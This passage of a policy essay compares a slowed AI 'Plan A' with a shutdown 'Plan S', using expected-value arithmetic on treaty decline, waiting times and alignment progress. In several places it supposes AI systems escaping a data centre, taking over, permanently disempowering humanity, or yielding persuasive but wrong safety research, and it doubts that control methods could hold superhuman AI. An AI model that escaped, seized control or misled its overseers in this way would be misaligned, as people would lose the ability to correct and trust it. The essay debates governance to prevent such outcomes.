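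- 20% for no slowdown

Let *x* be the chance that the deal declines, *A* the chance of a good outcome if it lasts, *F* the chance if it fails, and *N* the chance with no deal. Making the deal is better if

(1 − *x*)*A* + *xF* > *N*.

With *x* = 0.48 and *A* = 0.95, the first term is 0.52 × 0.95 ≈ 49%. So even if every failed deal ends in disaster, Plan A beats the 20% for a race. The crude slowdown, at 26%, is only slightly better than a race. Under the same assumption, the crude slowdown would be worse than racing if the risk of decline were above 60%, and Plan A would be worse if it were above 79%.

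This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because all the inputs are guesses by one person, who helped to write the plan that comes out best. Other guesses from the same group are less optimistic. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if Plan A happens. Lifland gives Plan A a 72% chance of avoiding an AI takeover, against 25% for a race at nearly full speed. His 72% may already allow for decline, but reducing it by 48% anyway still leaves 37%.

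The comparison changes a lot if the default path is fairly safe. If *N* is 90%, a failed deal would have to turn out well about 85% of the time, since (0.90 − 0.49)/0.48 ≈ 0.85. The table repeats this calculation for other values of *N*. Its last column again measures danger as the number of times people would in effect have to survive the original race.

| Chance of a good outcome with no deal | How often failed deals must turn out well | How dangerous a failed deal may be, compared with no deal |
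|---|---|---|
| 20% | Never | Any amount |
| 50% | 1% of the time | 6 times |
| 70% | 43% | 2.4 times |
| 80% | 64% | 2 times |
| 90% | 85% | 1.6 times |

If a failed deal doubles the danger, making one is worthwhile only for someone who thinks the default path is less than about 80% safe. Most of the people who wrote Plan A think it is far less safe than that. Someone who thinks the default is 90% safe would probably also give a lasting deal a better than 95% chance of going well, but this hardly strengthens the case for a deal. Even if that chance were 99%, failed deals would have to turn out well 80% of the time for making one to be worthwhile.

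Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if a deal collapsed, the world would be no worse off than if nobody had made it. If he's right, *F* is at least as large as *N*, and a deal is worth making whenever a lasting one would be better than a race. Forethought disputes his claim because of the chips that would have accumulated by the time the deal collapsed.

The timing of failures is a reason to assume a fairly low *F* for Plan A. On Lifland's figures, most failures would come in the first five years, before the plan had done most of its safety research. If the default path is as dangerous as the plan's authors think, the plan passes the test even when *F* is zero. The timing matters more to someone who thinks the default path is less dangerous.

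### How long to wait

While a deal is working, governments have to decide when to go on to superintelligence. Waiting gives researchers more time, but it also gives the deal more time to fail. Let *S* be the chance of success if developers proceed now, *B* the chance if the deal fails first, and *h* the yearly risk of decline. A year's wait raises *S* by some amount *g*. But there is a chance *h* that the deal fails during the year, in which case the chance of success falls from *S* to *B*. The expected loss is *h*(*S* − *B*), so waiting pays while

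*g* > *h*(*S* − *B*).

This treats time as continuous. In whole-year steps, the right-hand side is divided by 1 − *h*, which makes little difference at these rates.

With *S* at 80%, *B* at 20% and a yearly risk of 4%, waiting is the better choice as long as research adds more than 2.4 percentage points a year to the chance of success. At a yearly risk of 9%, research has to add more than 5.4 points a year.

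Waiting risks little at the beginning, when *S* is not much higher than *B*. If developers had a 30% chance of success by proceeding now and a 20% chance after a collapse, then even with a 9% annual risk of collapse, they should wait as long as each year adds more than 0.9 percentage points to their chance of success. This threshold rises as their prospects improve, because a collapse would then reduce their chance of success by more. A government that correctly believes it has nearly solved alignment therefore has a stronger reason to hurry than one that has barely started.

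Provisions that make a failed deal less harmful also reduce the yearly progress needed to justify waiting. With *S* at 80% and a 4% yearly risk, raising *B* from 20% to 60% cuts the required progress from 2.4 points a year to 0.8. If accumulated chips reduce *B* to zero, the requirement rises to 3.2 points. So building up a lot of compute under a plan creates pressure to finish quickly.

Waiting carries other dangers besides decline. Astral Codex Ten argues that the risk from AI falls as researchers work on alignment, while the risk from disasters that AI might have prevented, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, keeps adding up. On its account, this alone would justify a delay of decades, but not centuries. Lifland similarly says that even if a deal were very stable, governments should probably aim for superintelligence within 30 to 100 years. For example, if the yearly risk of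 a disaster that ends all hope of success were 0.2% and *S* were 80%, waiting would be worthwhile until progress fell below 0.16 points a year, which could take a very long time.

The same reasoning applies to the end of Plan A, where superintelligence arrives soon after governments hand trusted AI systems final control over nuclear weapons. Astral Codex Ten says the timing is only meant to keep the story moving. Once those systems could stop anyone from wrecking the deal, waiting would carry little danger, and if they said they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time.

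The rule is hard to apply in practice because nobody can observe *S*. Officials would have to rely on estimates from researchers who might be wrong or might want to proceed. They also may not know whether the deal is still working, since half of Lifland's risk is impairment. A government could keep waiting without knowing that a rival had already started to race.

### How the rule applies to Plan A and Plan S

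Plan A and Plan S differ mainly in how fast *S* is expected to rise. Under Plan A, huge numbers of expert-level AI systems would work on alignment, while under Plan S people would do most of the work, with help from today's AI systems at best.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose *S* starts at 20% and can never exceed 95%, and a failed deal always leaves a 20% chance of success. Research closes the gap between *S* and 95% at a rate of 30% a year if it goes fast and 5% if it goes slowly. Developers wait exactly as long as the rule recommends. The two rates are invented because nobody knows what the real ones would be.

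| Yearly risk of decline | Best wait, fast progress | Overall chance of success | Best wait, slow progress | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 5 years | 57% | 9 years | 32% |
| 4% | 7 years | 70% | 16 years | 42% |
| 1% | 11 years | 85% | 36 years | 64% |

If the risk of decline is the same under both plans, fast progress is worth more than 20 percentage points. A supporter of Plan S has to believe that AI help wouldn't produce such fast progress, that it would be too dangerous to obtain, or that a shutdown would last much longer than a slowdown. Different critics of Plan A make each of these arguments.

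### The case for scaling early

Lifland thinks Plan S would be a big improvement on any kind of race. His favorite version of it would halt capabilities for at least three to five years, then scale up to expert-level AI and superintelligence much more slowly than Plan A would. He prefers Plan A mainly because he thinks a deal is quite likely to decline. If a deal dissolved after three years, both plans would have gained the same time, but under Plan A, AI systems would have kept improving and done a lot of useful work, much more than under Plan S.

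He would also rather have researchers study AI systems that are closer to being able to take over, as long as they can be highly confident of doing so safely. Another Plan A author gives the example of a long slowdown before the transformer was invented. Researchers might have spent years on the safety of older designs, then found that most of their work didn't apply to the new one.

Advanced AI might also help develop technologies that stabilise a deal, which is why Lifland guesses that decline is more likely under Plan S. The follow-up post *Plan A* suggests speeding up work on lie detectors and ways to audit AI without revealing secrets, both of which would make cheating harder. But Lifland isn't confident in this guess, because AI progress could also be destabilising. It would certainly make the two countries' economies and militaries change faster, and a shift in relative power is one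 of the most common reasons rivals abandon an agreement.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that under Plan A, governments can adjust the pace of the public projects to stay ahead of any covert one. They can't simply speed up, because a covert project would probably be stealing much of its progress from them. But if the public projects stand still, a large covert project might eventually build something dangerous. He also points to the economic benefits that expert-level AI would bring while the deal lasted.

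He has said that if he became convinced governments can make stable deals that last for decades, he would see this as a strong argument for something like Plan S. He would also want to go faster than Plan A if a ten-year slowdown required simply trusting the Chinese Communist Party not to take over the world.

### The case for stopping

Nate Soares objects to the idea that *S* would rise at all. According to Mowshowitz, Soares calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. But he thinks the answer to the alignment problem is probably that nobody should push to superintelligence with anything like modern methods.

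Soares also expects researchers who rely on AI help to settle on wrong answers. The estimated value of *S* in the waiting rule would then go up while the true value stayed the same. A billion AI researchers might produce many persuasive papers, and officials who followed the rule would then proceed with confidence. Every extra year of this research could therefore make a mistaken decision to proceed more likely. This is the most serious objection to Plan A, and it's hard to test. The best evidence would come from problems where AI systems propose a safety method and people can later check independently whether it worked.

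Another critic, who has a more modest version of this worry, doubts that control methods would be good enough for AI that outperforms top experts. The critic also thinks it very unlikely that dozens of companies would apply the best available methods every time for years, and says that what AI is good at, or becoming good at, is not what holds back the most important alignment research. If so, the fast progress in the table may be an illusion even if nobody is fooled by wrong answers, because AI would speed up only the easier parts of the research.

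Some people prefer Plan S because it is simpler. One describes it as training no new AI until there is a very strong consensus that it's a good idea. Plan A would need regulators to repeatedly make subtle judgements about safety arguments while companies kept their momentum and chips accumulated. This critic thinks Plan A makes sense only if governments prove surprisingly good at this, and would like to see much less corruption in Washington after the 2028 election before relying on them. Lifland agrees that the early part of Plan S is harder to mess up, and that Plan A carries more risk of someone misjudging how fast to scale.

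The same critic questions how much Plan A's advanced AI would help people make decisions. Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts, worked without language models. If better public debate mostly requires well-designed systems, governments could have it under Plan S too.

A simple rule might also last longer than a complicated one. Governments can hold to a line such as "no new frontier training" partly because everybody can see where it is. If they move past it, they have to negotiate each further step, and there may be no other obvious place to stop. Supporters of a shutdown cite human cloning, which countries have largely refrained from, and to some extent nuclear power. Both examples show that people can turn away from a technology for decades, but neither technology offered countries military and economic advantages comparable to those of advanced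 AI.

In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) considers how timing affects the difficulty of a pause. Plan A would hold AI at expert level from about 2035, when a halt would threaten far more jobs, profits and military power than it would today, but the danger would also be easier to see. In several of Kokotajlo's tabletop exercises, leaders suddenly agreed to shut AI down after an incident such as an AI escaping from a data centre, but usually too late. Plan A would have inspectors and a working agreement in place before any such incident, so it should depend less on leaders suddenly changing their minds.

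People also disagree about what counts as success. One critic expects that even if Plan A avoided extinction, humanity would almost certainly be permanently disempowered, with AI systems controlling nearly all of the future. The critic thinks Plan S might be slightly worse at preventing extinction but better at preventing disempowerment, because it would give people more chances to take the problem seriously. Anyone who counts permanent disempowerment as failure should use a much lower *S* for Plan A than its authors do.

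### What decades of waiting would be for

Raymond Arnold, who works at the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, has focused on how long a deal would hold, which Mowshowitz describes as a way of choosing among versions of Plan A and Plan S. The question matters because the plans differ partly in the length of the first halt. Plan A would stop training for most of a year, Lifland's preferred version of Plan S for at least three to five years, and stronger versions for decades. A long halt would carry little risk if the deal were sure to last 50 years, but on Lifland's figures, a four-year halt would have a 31% chance of ending in decline before any scaling began.

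A long halt also needs some way of raising *S*. One possibility is that the world would become safer during the halt. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement points to how much more peaceful and democratic Europe has become since 1926. The commenter would feel much better about restarting AI development if the great powers were one day as friendly as France and Germany are now. That could happen, but Europe went through the Second World War before France and Germany became friends.

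Another commenter would use the time to make people more intelligent, for example through genetic engineering, and leave the hard questions to those smarter people. This commenter thinks humanity may be as far from understanding alignment as the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. Kokotajlo replied that greatly increasing most people's intelligence within 30 years was almost impossible, and that many of the people now racing to build superintelligence are already very clever. Others were more optimistic about the science, and one expected genetic engineering of embryos to work within a couple of decades. But the children would then have to grow up, so a plan that relied on them would need a deal lasting about 40 years.

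The most interesting proposal in that discussion would make the deal's survival less important. Governments would dismantle the chip industry, a step that Scher and colleagues left out of their treaty, and break up the teams that know how to build it. The commenter who proposed this estimates that rebuilding the industry and training cutting-edge AI after a collapse would take 10 to 20 years. Governments could revive the deal in that time. If they managed this half the time, a 4% yearly risk of collapse would mean a 2% yearly risk of a renewed race.

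Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about covert projects. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would matter little in Plan A's world, which has an enormous supply of compute, but could be decisive in a world that had dismantled almost all its other chips. The commenter replied that spies would probably find such a project and that most of its chips would wear out after about five years. Lifland objected that although a collapse might be less dangerous, the deal would also have produced much less useful work from AI.

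Dismantling the industry would also be harder politically. The commenter first thought the stock-market crash would be at most twice as large as the one Plan A would cause. After another participant objected that a century's delay should cost investors much more than a decade's, the commenter raised the estimate to between two and three times as large.

### How stable a shutdown would have to be

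The simple model's assumption that fast progress starts immediately favors Plan A. If progress is instead slow for the five years before expert-level AI arrives, and the yearly risk of decline is 9% in those years and 4% afterwards, Plan A's overall chance of success falls from 70% to 53%. A shutdown with the same risks and slow progress throughout would have a 37% chance. With these numbers, Plan A remains the better choice unless scaling to expert level carries more than about a 30% risk of catastrophe.

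Even if scaling were perfectly safe, a shutdown with a steady 2% yearly risk of decline would do about as well as Plan A, and one with a 1% risk would do better, at 64%. If scaling carried a 15% risk of catastrophe, a shutdown could match Plan A with a yearly risk of about 3%. So a supporter of Plan S has to argue that a shutdown's yearly risk would be a third or less of the 9% that Lifland's figures imply for the early years, but doesn't have to show that it would last forever.

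An agreement with a 2% yearly risk of failing has an even chance of lasting about 35 years. None of the seven arms-control agreements went that long without serious trouble. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol have lasted longer, but the treaty let the strongest countries keep their weapons and the protocol let companies sell substitutes. A shutdown would stop the two leading countries from building something that both badly want, so 2% looks optimistic unless they also dismantle the chip industry or something frightens them enough to change what they want. Until there is better evidence that either will happen, Lifland's case for scaling early is the stronger one for people who think AI can help with alignment. People who share Soares's doubts have little reason to accept it, because they think the extra research would not make superintelligence any safer.
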